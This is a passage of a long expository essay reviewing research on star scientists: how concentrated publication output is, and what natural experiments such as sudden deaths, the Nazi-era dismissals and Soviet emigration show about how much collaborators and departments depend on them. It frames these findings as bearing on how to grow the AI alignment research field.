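# Star researchers and the growth of young scientific fields, and what they imply for AI alignment research

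## What a star researcher is, and how unequal scientific output is

A star researcher, or star scientist, is one whose output or influence is among the very highest in their field. In nearly every field where this has been measured, a small share of authors write a large share of the papers, and an even larger share of the very highly cited ones. Statisticians, sociologists and economists have measured this inequality since the 1920s. If a few people produce most of a field's results, the field may depend on them. It is also possible that many people could have produced those results, and that the few who are famous for them got there first or had larger laboratories.

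The answer is relevant to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when those systems are more capable than people. The field has grown from a handful of people to many hundreds. Anyone who wants it to grow further has to choose between searching for a few exceptional researchers and training many competent ones, and that choice depends partly on how much the exceptional ones matter.

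Alignment research is also a young field, meaning one with few senior people and no agreed problems, methods or standards of success. Age in years is only a rough guide to whether a field is young in this sense. In organic chemistry, a newcomer can learn from textbooks what counts as a good result, and thousands of professors could supervise the work. In a young field, only a few people know what counts as a good result, if anyone does. This suggests that young fields depend more on individuals than old ones do, but that is a guess. Most of the measurements come from chemistry, physics and biology, which have the long publication records required.

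### Counting papers

Alfred Lotka made the classic count in 1926. He went through the name index of *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907 to 1916, letters A and B only, and tallied how many chemists had one entry, how many had two, and so on. He did the same with a history of physics that listed only outstanding contributions. In both cases the number of authors with *k* papers came to roughly 1/*k*² of the number with one paper. This is Lotka's law. The fractions 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to about 1.645, so the one-paper authors make up 1/1.645 of the total, or 61%. For a field of 1,000 authors the law gives:

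| Papers written | Authors | Papers by these authors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 608 | 608 |
| 2 | 152 | 304 |
| 3 | 68 | 203 |
| 4 | 38 | 152 |
| 5 | 24 | 122 |
| 6 to 10 | 52 | 393 |
| More than 10 | 58 | about 2,470 |

The last figure depends on the maximum number of papers allowed per author. Here the maximum is set at 608, because the law predicts fewer than one author in total above that number. With that limit, the 58 most productive people write well over half of all the papers.

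*Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (Bensman and Smolinsky, 2016) re-examines Lotka's data and method. Of Lotka's 6,891 chemists, 3,991 (57.9%) had a single entry, close to the 61% expected under the law. But Lotka found his exponents, 1.888 for the chemists and 2.021 for the physicists, by drawing a straight line through points on logarithmic axes, a method that statisticians now consider unreliable. He also left the most productive scientists out of the fit, excluding chemists with more than 30 works and physicists with more than 17. The excluded chemists had written 3,818 of the 22,934 works, and one of them, the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden, had written 346.

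Later tests of Lotka's law in other fields have had mixed results. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) reviews several of them. Publications in dentistry followed the inverse square law exactly, but Schorr found in 1974 that it did not fit library science and proposed an inverse fourth power law instead. Under an inverse fourth power law, about 92% of authors have only one paper, and far fewer have many papers than under the inverse square law.

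Much larger datasets than Lotka's show the same general shape. *The Skewness of Scientific Productivity* (Ruiz-Castillo and Costas, 2014) sorted 7.7 million articles from 2003 to 2011 into 30 fields. On average, about 69% of a field's authors published only one article in that period, while the most productive 5.9% accounted for 35% of publications. (The 69% may be somewhat too high, because the software that matched names to people sometimes split one person into several.) The shape of the distribution varied little between fields, even though average output ranged from about 1.5 articles per author in sociology to 8.2 in astronomy. *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce* (Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans, 2014) found that fewer than 1% of 15.2 million scientists published something in every year from 1996 to 2011. This core accounted for 41.7% of all papers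 from the period and 87.1% of those with more than 1,000 citations.

The way co-authored papers are counted affects who ranks as a star much more than it affects how unequal output is. Martin, Ball and colleagues (2013), in *Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing*, studied the *Physical Review* journals from 1893 to 2009. When they gave every author full credit for every paper, members of huge collaborations crowded the top of the list. Papers with fifty or more authors were under 1% of the total, but when the researchers removed them, only one of the fifty most prolific authors remained in the top fifty. When they instead divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the top 20% still produced about 80% of the output.

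### Price's square-root claim

In 1963, Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, proposed a more extreme rule, that half of the papers in a field come from the square root of the number of its authors. Ten people would write half the papers in a field of 100, and a hundred people would do so in a field of 10,000. The claim still circulates, and *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) presents it as a consequence of Lotka's law.

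Price gave a version of the following derivation in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976). Suppose that in a field of *N* authors the most productive has about *N* papers, the next *N*/2, the next *N*/3, and so on, as an inverse-square law implies when authors are ranked by output. The top *r* authors then have *N*(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*r*) papers between them, or roughly *N* log *r*, and the whole field has roughly *N* log *N*. The share of the top *r* is therefore log *r* / log *N*, which equals one half when *r* is the square root of *N*.

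The derivation of the square-root rule depends on the far tail of the distribution, the part of the data that Lotka dropped. Price noted in the 1976 paper that this tail is thinner than the derivation requires. Among the most productive authors, the number with at least *n* papers falls as 1/*n*², but the derivation requires 1/*n*. Recalculating with a distribution that Price considered a close fit to the real tail gives the top 32 of 1,000 authors about 24% of the papers, less than half the share predicted by the square-root rule.

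Lotka's chemists don't fit the rule either. There were 6,891 of them, and the square root of that is 83. The chemists with more than 30 works wrote 3,818 between them, and there were at least twelve such chemists, since nobody had more than 346. Even if everyone else in the top 83 had written 30, the group's total would be under 6,000, or 26% of all the works. Glänzel and Schubert (1985), in *Price distribution*, worked out an exact probability distribution that obeys the rule and found no empirical support for it as a model of publication productivity.

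*Price's law is not intensive* (2021), a blog post, points out that the rule also has a logical problem, because it cannot hold both for separate fields and for the larger field they form when combined. Suppose two identical fields with no authors in common each have 100 authors, ten of whom write half the papers. In the combined field, 20 of the 200 authors write half the papers, but the rule predicts about 14. This matters for a small field, where the boundary is a matter of taste and a slightly wider definition can double the number of authors. It is safer to say that about a fifth of the authors write most of the papers than to use the square root.

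### Departments and individuals

Scientific output can become more equal between institutions while becoming less equal between people. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2015), in *Collaboration, Stars, and the Changing Organization of Science*, followed evolutionary biology from 1980 onwards and weighted each paper by the citations it received in the field's four society journals. The top 20% of departments produced 75% of this citation-weighted output in 1980 and 60% in 2000. Over the same period, the share produced by the top 20% of scientists rose from 70% to 80%, mostly during the 1980s. The citation-weighted output needed to rank among the top fifty scientists grew fivefold, while the average hardly changed.

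Agrawal and colleagues think that collaboration explains both trends. The mean number of authors on a paper rose from 2.3 in 1980 to 3.8 in 2005, and co-authors worked further apart and at institutions of more unequal rank. E-mail and file sharing made it easier to keep working with former students who had moved away, and stars have more former students. To see why the number matters, suppose the value of working with any one former student is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *M*, and each scientist works with the best of *n* students. The expected value of the best match is *M* × *n*/(*n* + 1), which is half of *M* with one student and nine tenths of *M* with nine. If better communication raises *M* from 10 to 20, the expected value rises by 5 for the scientist with one student and by 9 for the scientist with nine, even if their abilities stay the same.

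Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this is descriptive, and other explanations would fit it. If they are right, a star's growing share of output includes joint work with people in lesser departments. They gave each author full credit for a paper. They report similar results when co-authors split the credit equally, though an equal split is only a guess at who did what.

### Why output is so unequal

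There are several explanations, and they differ in what a field would lose along with its stars.

One explanation is that scientists differ greatly in ability. Most human abilities do not vary a hundredfold, so modest differences in ability would have to produce large differences in output. William Shockley, who shared the Nobel Prize for the transistor, suggested in 1957 how this could happen. He had counted publications and patents at laboratories such as Los Alamos and found, as the blog Nintil recounts, that they followed a log-normal distribution, the lopsided curve that results when many independent factors multiply. He suggested that a paper requires a series of separate skills, such as choosing a problem, recognising a result and knowing when to stop and write. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each of eight such skills will produce 1.5⁸ times as much, or about 26 times.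 If this explanation is right, stars are hard to replace.

The economist Sherwin Rosen reached a very different conclusion in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). He gave two reasons why a few performers earn so much more than others who are nearly as good. Audiences do not accept several mediocre performances as a substitute for one excellent one, and a recording lets one performer serve the entire market at little extra cost. A slightly more talented performer can then earn most of the reward. Scientific papers have both properties. If two methods solve the same problem and one is 5% more accurate, a hundred research groups that need a method may all use and cite the better one. It would then have 100 citations and the other none, yet without it each group would have lost 5% in accuracy. Under Rosen's account, the rewards of stars are far out of proportion to what would be lost without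 them.

The sociologist Robert Merton described a feedback he named the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more. When two scientists do equally good work, the better known gets more of the credit, which then attracts money, students and further credit. Price modeled a version of this mathematically. In his model, each of 1,000 identical scientists draws a ball from an urn that holds one red ball and one black. A red ball counts as a success, and the scientist puts it back with another red ball and draws again. A black ball ends the game. Half of the scientists fail on the first draw. Of the 500 who succeed, two thirds succeed a second time, three quarters of those succeed a third time, and so on. By the end, about ten of the thousand have 99 successes or more.

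No player in this game has any talent, yet the number of players with exactly *n* successes is 1,000/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)), which is very nearly an inverse-square law for large *n*. So a good fit to Lotka's law is not evidence that the most prolific researchers are more talented than the rest.

The Matthew effect is harder to show in real careers, because better scientists would get both more recognition and more citations anyway. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang got round this in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014) by studying only papers that scientists had published before becoming investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious American appointment. The appointment could not have changed the quality of those papers. Citations to them rose afterwards compared with similar papers by other scientists, but the rise was small and brief. It was larger for papers whose quality was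 uncertain and for scientists who had been less well known.

Research funding seems to accumulate more strongly than citations do. In *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (2018), Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt compared young Dutch scientists whose nearly equal review scores put them just above or just below the cut-off for an early-career grant. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much research funding as the others, in part because some of those who missed out stopped applying. Because the two groups' scores were so close, the gap is hard to attribute to ability.

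Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tried to separate luck from whatever is stable about a scientist. Their main sample was 2,887 physicists with publishing careers of at least twenty years, and they measured a paper's impact by how many citations it had ten years after publication. They found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any other in the sequence. Most scientists do publish their most-cited paper early or in mid-career, but only because they write most of their papers then.

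Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model in which every paper, whoever writes it, draws its impact from the same distribution. The model failed. In the data, scientists whose other papers did well also had better best papers, and the relation did not have the form that shared luck would produce. They then wrote the impact of a paper as

*c* = *Q* × *p*

where *p* is the luck of the project, which follows the same distribution for everyone, and *Q* is a factor that belongs to the scientist and stays the same for a whole career. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and one can compare the two parts. They estimated a variance of 0.93 for log *p* and 0.21 for log *Q*. For a single paper, then, luck accounts for about four fifths of the variation. But luck averages out. Over 30 papers its contribution to a scientist's average falls to 0.93/30, or about 0.03, well below the 0.21 that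 comes from *Q*. One hit reveals little about its author, whereas a long record reveals a good deal.

Differences in *Q* have a large effect on how many citations a scientist's best paper can be expected to get. A physicist with a *Q* of 1.2 must write at least 100 papers to expect 30 citations for the best one, while a physicist with a *Q* of 10 who writes the same number can expect 250. Ranking scientists by *Q* also identified Nobel laureates more accurately than ranking them by total citations or number of papers. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) applied the model to other creative professions and got consistent results.

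Sinatra and colleagues do not know what *Q* reflects. It could be talent, but the mathematics would be the same if it stood for a good university, a large subfield or habits of publication. The physicists they studied had also lasted two decades in research, so the sample includes hardly anyone who left early. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) adds that the *Q* model describes differences between people and was not meant to capture how one person's impact changes over a career. The paper's own model of hot streaks addresses those changes.

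*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) goes further in its criticism. It starts from an older model in which scientists pick a few papers at random, cite them and copy some of their references. That model contradicts the findings on physicists, but an upgraded version can reproduce them without assuming any hidden talent. Present evidence firmly establishes that scientists' records differ persistently, but it is only plausible, not proven, that the difference lies in the scientists themselves.

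### Three kinds of star

Researchers disagree on who counts as a star scientist. *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (Shirouyeh, Schiffauerova and Ebadi, 2024) collects the definitions in use. Some studies take the top 1% by citations who also meet a condition on grants, and others take people whose publications and citations exceed the mean by three standard deviations. Others set the cut-off at five patents, twenty patents or the top 5% of patent holders. One well-known definition covers anyone with very large funding, very many citations, leading patents or membership of the US National Academy of Sciences. Agrawal and colleagues use a broader definition, the top 10% of evolutionary biologists by accumulated citation-weighted papers.

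These cut-offs reflect three different ideas of what a star is. A star by output produces an exceptional amount, measured by number of papers or by papers weighted by citations. A star by ability would do exceptional work on an ordinary project with ordinary resources. Nobody observes this ability directly, and *Q* is at best a proxy for it. A star by influence makes other people's work better or helps them produce more. Economists call the effect of one researcher on the output of others a spillover.

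A prolific author whose papers nobody uses is a star by a plain count of papers, but not by citation-weighted output. Such an author would have a low *Q* and almost no spillover. These people need not be rare. Across the authors in their 30 fields, Ruiz-Castillo and Costas found a correlation of only 0.02 between the number of articles someone publishes and the average citations per article. Most of those authors had a single article, whose citations are largely luck, and this probably hides some of the relation. Azvolinsky's *Does Productivity Diminish Research Quality?* reports on a study from Montreal and Leiden in which established researchers who published more were also more likely to see their papers widely cited, though those who had started in 2009 or later showed a different pattern. The estimates of Sinatra and colleagues also imply a moderate positive correlation, about 0.34,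 between the logarithms of *Q* and of the number of papers. Still, a count of papers is a poor way to find people whose work others need.

A researcher may publish little but read everyone's drafts, spot the error in the proof and know which experiment to try next. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Francis Galton described scientists who showed their powers through "a continuous flow of helpful suggestions and criticisms", each too small for the history books. His example was a member of the Lunar Society, the club of James Watt and Matthew Boulton, who apparently had great influence but was remembered only by name. Such a researcher is a star by influence and quite possibly by ability, but would not be identified by a ranking of papers or citations. These people probably matter more than usual in a young field, where much of the know-how is not in print, though they are just as hard to identify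 there.

### Concentration and dependence

Concentration is the share of a field's output that comes from its few most productive researchers. It differs from dependence, which is how much less the field would achieve, or how much later, if a given person were absent. Counting a field's output is enough to measure concentration but not dependence, which involves a comparison with something that did not happen.

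A researcher's share of a field's output doesn't measure how much the field depends on them. Suppose ten people prove twenty theorems in a decade, and one mathematician proves half of them. If the others would have proved nine of those ten theorems a year or so later, the field would still have ended the decade with nineteen theorems without that mathematician. Now suppose that in another field ten people prove two theorems each, all using software that one of them maintains and nobody else understands. The field would stop without that person, even though they prove only 10% of the theorems.

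People often take evidence that scientific influence is concentrated among a few researchers as evidence that science depends on only those few. In 1972 the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole attacked the view, which they traced to the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, that science advances through the labour of many mediocre people. The Spectator (1972) reported that they had demolished it and had shown that only a minority of scientists contribute to progress. The Coles relied largely on citations, which showed that influential papers mostly cite the work of a few scientists. This is good evidence that influence is concentrated, but it does not settle whether the cited few could have managed without uncited measurements, referees and assistants, or whether somebody else would have written the cited papers a little later.

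To measure dependence one needs a case in which a person really was absent, for a reason that had nothing to do with how the field was going. The unexpected death of a star is such a case, and economists have made much use of it. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which means comparing the change in a group hit by an event with the change in a similar group that was not. Four invented numbers are enough to show how it works. They are papers per person per year, in the five years before and after a death:

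| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborators of a star who died | 4.0 | 3.4 | −0.6 |
| Collaborators of a star who lived | 3.8 | 3.6 | −0.2 |

The bereaved group's output fell by 0.6 papers a year (top row), but the death may not explain the whole drop, because the comparison group's output also fell by 0.2, perhaps because its members were getting older or grants were getting scarcer. Comparing the two groups only in the "after" column gives a gap of 0.2, which leaves out the bereaved group's earlier lead. Subtracting the comparison group's change from the bereaved group's gives −0.6 − (−0.2) = −0.4, so the estimated effect of the death is a loss of 0.4 papers a year per collaborator.

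The estimate depends on the assumption that, without the death, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't check this directly, but they can check whether the groups were moving in parallel before the event. They prefer sudden deaths to departures for a new job, since a star may leave because a department is in decline. The estimate also covers only the people in the table. If other researchers took up the dead star's problems and published as many extra papers as the collaborators lost, the field as a whole would have lost no papers, but the estimate would still be −0.4.

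## What collaborators lose when a star dies or leaves

Established scientists may owe part of their output to a star they work with. The star might give them ideas, catch their mistakes, supply a skill they lack or introduce them to funders. This spillover is hard to measure because scientists choose their collaborators. Good researchers tend to work with other good researchers, so a star's coauthors would probably publish more than average even if they got nothing from the star. Partnerships can also end because a line of research has stopped producing results, in which case the collaborators' output would have fallen anyway.

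A sudden death avoids both problems because nobody chooses it and its timing is unrelated to how well the coauthors' research is going.

### Sudden deaths in the life sciences

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly. They started with 10,349 elite scientists, roughly 5% of the profession in the United States. Each met at least one of seven criteria, such as very high citations, very large funding or an early-career prize. Of these, 248 died between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger, while still active in research. Azoulay and colleagues determined the causes of death from obituaries or by asking former collaborators, and excluded the 136 scientists whose colleagues could have anticipated the death.

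The remaining 112 died at an average age of 57, having published about 140 papers each. They had 5,267 coauthors on the faculties of American medical schools, or 47 per star. Nearly all could be paired with a control, a coauthor of an elite scientist who had not died. The controls were at a similar career stage, had a similar record of output up to the death, and had worked with their own star about as much and as recently. Output was measured in papers per year, with each paper weighted by the average number of citations to articles in its journal.

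After a star died, the coauthors' output fell by 8.2%. Some of this drop is mechanical, because they could no longer start new papers with the star. When Azoulay and colleagues counted only papers written without the star, the drop was 5.3%. As a check, they also assigned made-up death dates to the control coauthors and found no effect, as expected.

The fall took three or four years to become statistically significant, and the coauthors never recovered. Grief would more likely cause an immediate drop that fades. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the fall was delayed because coauthors need time to use up the star's last ideas, and because many would feel the loss only when they next applied for a grant. Grants typically run for three to five years.

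Coauthors lost about 5% of their output even though most of these relationships were weak. The average pair had written fewer than three papers together, the last about nine years before the death. If 47 coauthors each lose 5.3% of their output, the combined loss is about what two and a half of them produce in a year, on top of the loss of the star's own papers.

### Lost ideas or lost connections

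How much science as a whole loses depends on why the coauthors lost output. It may lose little if stars mainly steer grants and favours towards their friends, because a death then moves those resources to other scientists. Science does lose if stars supply ideas that their coauthors cannot get elsewhere.

Azoulay and colleagues tested whether losing the star's connections hurt coauthors by checking whether they suffered more when the star had been well connected. They found no significant difference for stars who had sat on the review panels of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, who had coauthors on those panels, or who linked otherwise separate groups of scientists. The star's former trainees, whom a mentor might be expected to favour, did not lose more than other coauthors.

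To test whether coauthors suffered from losing the star's ideas, they compared the subject terms that the National Library of Medicine had attached to each scientist's papers, leaving out joint papers. Their estimates imply that output fell by about 17% among the quarter of coauthors whose subjects overlapped most with the star's, and by about 6% among the rest. (The paper gives 12.2% for the first group, which seems to be the extra loss, not the total.) Coauthors also lost more output if the star was highly cited, about 11% against 3%, but not significantly more if the star was highly funded. A few coauthors had only ever appeared with the star in the middle of a long author list, where life scientists usually put people who had little contact with each other. These coauthors had no net loss.

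A third possibility is that research teams lost a skill they needed. If so, the star's most frequent or most recent collaborators should have suffered most, but the differences were small and not statistically significant.

The case against lost connections as an explanation is weaker than it looks. Only about five of the 112 stars had sat on an NIH panel in the five years before they died, and the margin of error is wide enough to include an extra loss of 8% for their coauthors. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test whether stars influenced journal editors. The result on shared subjects is only just statistically significant. Lost ideas explain the whole pattern better, but lost connections may well have played some part.

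Stars also differ in how much they help others. Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, measured helpfulness by how often other scientists thanked a researcher in their papers' acknowledgements. Oettl's 2008 draft, *Productivity and Helpfulness*, combined this measure with productivity to sort 415 immunologists into four types. According to *Filling the Gap* (Poege, Gaessler and colleagues, 2026), Oettl showed that the death of a helpful star significantly reduced the productivity of others. Acknowledgements can reveal the kind of person Galton described, whose suggestions never earn authorship. But the measure is imperfect because authors also thank eminent people out of politeness.

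Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, examined the role of shared topics in more detail. They followed 9,263 pairs of a coauthor and a star, using 63 life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008. In their measure, two journals are close if they cite the same journals in similar proportions, and two scientists are close if they publish in close journals. Joint papers again do not count. They then compared the closest 40% of coauthors and the most distant 15% with the group in between. The table gives the change in output after the death, relative to that middle group:

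| Measure of output | Closest 40% | Most distant 15% |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | −11.1% | −13.5% |
| Papers with above-median citations | −13.3% | −9.8% |
| Papers weighted by journal citations | −18.3% | No significant difference |
| Papers in the top 15% by citations | −10.6% | No significant difference |

The left-hand column is consistent with Azoulay and colleagues' finding that people who worked on the star's own topics had the largest drop in good work. Si and Wang suggest that the distant coauthors lost access to a skill that was hard to replace. A clinician who loses the one statistician she works with may run fewer trials, even if her best ideas never came from the statistician.

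The loss among distant coauthors is less certain. Si and Wang chose their cut-offs after plotting the data, although other cut-offs gave similar results. A formal test could not rule out that the effect changes steadily with distance. They also had no control group of scientists who had lost nobody, so the percentages are differences between groups of bereaved coauthors. Their stars were unusual even among stars, because Si and Wang searched for people whose output had dropped from more than 20 papers a year to fewer than three. Most people who publish more than 20 papers a year presumably run large laboratories.

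### Colleagues in the same department

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, including the universities. By the end of 1934 German universities had dismissed 13.6% of their physicists, 13.1% of their chemists and 18.3% of their mathematicians, among them Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. Some departments lost many scientists and others lost none. *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) used this difference to study the scientists who stayed, with data on all German universities from 1925 to 1938. It found that their productivity did not depend on the number or quality of their local colleagues, and that losing even very good colleagues did not affect it.

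In an early version of the article with the same title, Waldinger (2008) also studied specialisms within departments. Theoretical physicists, for example, did no worse after losing other theoretical physicists in their department. But losing a coauthor of average quality reduced an average scientist's productivity by 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. (Mathematicians wrote too few joint papers to study.) The abstract of the 2012 article mentions only the local result, so the figures for coauthors come from the working papers.

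Waldinger therefore agrees with Azoulay and colleagues that losing a coauthor hurts, but they differ on which coauthors suffer. In Germany, only those who had published with the dismissed scientist in the previous four years were affected, while in the American data old collaborators lost nearly as much as recent ones. The German pattern looks more like the loss of a working partner than of a distant source of ideas. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because German scientists who lost a very good coauthor also published less of the work they did without that coauthor.

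Colleagues in the same building matter surprisingly little. One explanation is that employers replace the people they lose. Poege and colleagues studied this in corporate research, using German social security records linked to patents. They compared about 3,500 co-inventors of 845 inventors who had died unexpectedly with the co-inventors of similar people who had not died. Over the next eight years, the bereaved inventors produced about 4% fewer patents, or 6% fewer when weighted by quality, though the 4% estimate is imprecise.

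The loss depended on where the collaborator worked. Inventors who lost a collaborator at another organisation produced 8% fewer patents, or 14% fewer when weighted by quality. For those who lost a collaborator at their own organisation, the effect was close to zero. Poege and colleagues think this is because a firm can hire a replacement, reassign staff and keep records of what the dead inventor knew, none of which helps a partner at another firm. In support of this, they found that a colleague's death caused a sizable loss at firms that were bad at hiring and at managing knowledge. The loss was also significant when the dead colleague had been a high performer, so even capable firms had trouble replacing their best people.

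Replacement probably does not explain Waldinger's result. The dismissals strongly predicted the later number and average quality of a scientist's colleagues, so the universities had not filled the gaps with equally good people. More likely, most scientists in a department, and even in a specialism as broad as theoretical physics, work on different problems and have little to offer each other. *Why Stars Matter*, by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, suggests another reason a department's average can mislead. When a department hired a star, colleagues in related areas became more productive and those in unrelated areas less so, and the two effects cancelled out.

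### Competitors on the same topic

Losing a star can also help people by removing a competitor. After the Soviet Union collapsed, 1,051 of its 12,224 active mathematicians (about 9%) emigrated. *Which Peers Matter* (Borjas and Doran, 2015) studied the 11,173 who stayed. Some had lost people who worked on the same topics, some department colleagues, and some coauthors, so the paper could compare the effects of all three losses.

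Emigration, unlike sudden death, is not random. The emigrants had published twice as many papers as those who stayed, and the groups they left may already have been developing differently. To address this, Borjas and Doran used surnames to predict who would leave. Jewish mathematicians had more reason to go, because they faced Soviet antisemitism and Israel offered them citizenship. Of those with a recognisably Jewish surname, 17.4% emigrated, compared with 7.8% of the others. A mathematician with many Jewish coauthors in 1980 was therefore likely to lose more coauthors after 1992, but could not have chosen them with that in mind, since hardly anyone expected the Soviet Union to collapse.

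The mathematicians who stayed published 7% to 8% more for every 10% of the researchers in their topic who left. Losing department colleagues had no consistent effect, and neither did losing coauthors, on average. But the 5% of mathematicians with the best coauthors published about 8% less for every 10% of their coauthors who emigrated, and their output without the emigrants also fell.

The opposite happened in the United States, where 336 of the emigrants settled. Soviet and American mathematicians had worked in isolation from each other and specialised differently. Soviet authors had published 1.4 papers for every American one on integral equations, but only 0.06 in statistics. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that Americans in the Soviet specialities published less after 1992 and were more likely to move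 to a weaker institution or stop publishing. An American whose mix of fields matched the Soviet one perfectly would have published about 2.2 fewer papers over 17 years than one whose mix was unrelated to it. That is a third of the average American's output in that time, though few people's work overlapped so completely.

Borjas and Doran explain both results with a model in which a new colleague brings ideas but also takes up resources. Suppose that a 1% increase in the number of mathematicians, and so in the stock of ideas, makes everyone φ% more productive. Let *s* be the share of output that is due to faculty posts, computers and other resources. If the number of mathematicians changes by *m*% and the resources stay fixed, then in the simplest version of the model each mathematician's productivity changes by about

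(φ − *s*) × *m* percent.

Suppose 10% of the mathematicians leave, so *m* is −10, and *s* is 0.3. If φ is 0.1, those who stay become 2% more productive, because gaining posts helps them more than losing ideas hurts them. If φ is 0.5, they become 2% less productive. In the long run, the resources may shrink along with the field. The change is then φ × *m*, a loss of 1% or 5%, so those who stay gain only while the posts of those who left remain open to them.

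This largely reconciles the studies. Coauthors get much from the star, so φ is high for them and they lose when the star goes. Strangers working on the same topic get little from the star that they couldn't read in a journal, but they compete with the star for jobs and journal space, so they gain. Department colleagues on other topics mostly get neither the help nor the competition.

Working on the same topic as the researchers who died or emigrated hurt American life scientists but helped Soviet mathematicians. These findings seem to conflict, but all of the life scientists had coauthored papers with the star, whereas most of the mathematicians had never written one with the emigrants. The emigration also freed hundreds of posts at once, in a system where people often waited years for someone to retire. A single death frees only one post, which a given coauthor is unlikely to want or get.

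### Students and the rest of the field

These studies mostly leave out students and recent trainees, who might lose the most. Azoulay and colleagues could observe only medical school faculty, so their data would not include a student who gave up on research after a supervisor's death. They also excluded former trainees less than five years past their degree. Si and Wang kept only coauthors who had also published without the star, in order to leave out students. Some evidence suggests that students are more vulnerable than professors. In the American data, the loss was larger for coauthors earlier in their careers and was not detectable among those more than 25 years past their degree. Another study by Waldinger found that the doctoral students of dismissed German professors did suffer.

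The studies of deaths also leave out any gains elsewhere in the field. Azoulay and colleagues point out that while a dead star's circle shrinks, another group may slowly grow to take its place. Similarly, in American mathematics, the emigrants' papers roughly made up for those their American competitors no longer wrote, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output grew much. Individuals can therefore be greatly affected while the field as a whole changes little.

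But a star who dies at 57 has already spent decades passing on ideas, and the coauthors keep what they learned. The estimates cover only the help the star would have given had they lived longer. The estimates would therefore leave out most of the contribution of someone who chose a field's first problems and taught its first researchers.

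## How stars attract recruits and train students

A star can also change who joins a department. If good scientists want eminent colleagues, a department that hires a star will attract better applicants for its next posts, even if nobody already there works any better. Studies that follow only a star's existing coauthors and colleagues cannot detect this recruitment effect, because they leave out the people who join later. Detecting it requires following whole departments for many years.

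### Dismissals and bombs

The scientists who stayed in German universities after the Nazi dismissals were, on the whole, as productive as before, but their departments became less productive and had still not recovered by 1980. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the loss of scientists with the loss of buildings in physics, chemistry and mathematics departments in Germany and Austria.

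Neither loss had much to do with how well a department was doing. Allied bombs destroyed some university buildings and spared others almost at random because the bombers aimed so badly. According to a Progress Forum post about the article, also called *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, only about a fifth of British bombs fell within five miles of their target. One raid on Karlsruhe and Stuttgart in 1941 also hit 25 other cities.

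Waldinger measured output in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely output varied in the data:

| | Loss of scientists | Loss of buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Initial fall in output for each 10% lost | 0.2 standard deviations | 0.05 standard deviations |
| Duration | At least until 1980 | Reversed by 1970 |
| Top-journal papers lost by affected departments | 9,576 (33.5%), from 1933 to 1980 | 1,028 (5.7%), from 1944 to 1980 |

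Losing a star scientist, someone in the top 5%, reduced a department's output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations in the long run, compared with 0.2 for an average scientist, according to passages quoted and summarised in the post *Bombs, Brains, and Science*. The dismissed scientists included many stars. About one in seven physicists were dismissed, but they had received 64% of all citations to physics papers from before 1933, and eleven of the dismissed scientists were Nobel laureates.

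The dismissed scientists' own work accounts for little of the 9,576 papers their departments lost. They published 1,181 papers in top journals over the same period, about an eighth of that total. Exile must have reduced their output, but even if they would have published twice as much in their old posts, that would explain only a quarter of the loss. Most would also have retired well before 1980. Since the colleagues who stayed did no worse, the rest of the loss must come mainly from the people the departments hired later, or failed to hire. Waldinger concludes that losing stars was so damaging because stars are key to attracting other successful scientists.

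German science as a whole probably lost fewer than 9,576 papers. The estimate comes from comparing departments that lost more scientists with departments that lost fewer or none. Suppose a young mathematician goes to Munich instead of Göttingen, and would publish 20 papers in either place. Göttingen loses 20 papers and Munich gains 20, so the gap between them grows by 40, though Germany has lost nothing. Other recruits and students went abroad, which was a loss to Germany but not to science. The post's example is Princeton, which took in Einstein, von Neumann and Eugene Wigner and became a new world centre of mathematics.

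Departments may also have hired weaker people because they had so many posts to fill. *A Missed Opportunity?* (2026) studied East Germany after reunification, when universities replaced nearly all their social science professors, and found that the new hires came from less select departments. The same could have happened at Göttingen, where more than half of the mathematicians had to leave. But the number of vacancies would not explain why losing a star was several times as bad as losing an average scientist, since either loss leaves one post to fill.

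The finding about buildings is harder to apply today. Baruffaldi and Gaessler point out in *The returns to physical capital* (2026) that universities can readily buy ordinary laboratory space and basic equipment. The bombs mostly destroyed cheap facilities and equipment of this kind. The damage claim for the Chemical Institute in Cologne was about $300,000 in 2011 dollars. A field that depends on one particle accelerator could not recover so easily from losing it.

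### Doctoral students

The dismissals did harm doctoral students. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, followed 690 people who earned mathematics doctorates from German universities between 1923 and 1938. Of those who had studied at the ten best departments, 25% later became full professors, compared with 12% of the others. Strong students often moved to Göttingen or Berlin to work with a leading mathematician, so this gap does not show that the better departments taught better. The dismissals made it possible to separate the effect of teaching from that of student ability, because they suddenly changed the quality of some faculties and not others.

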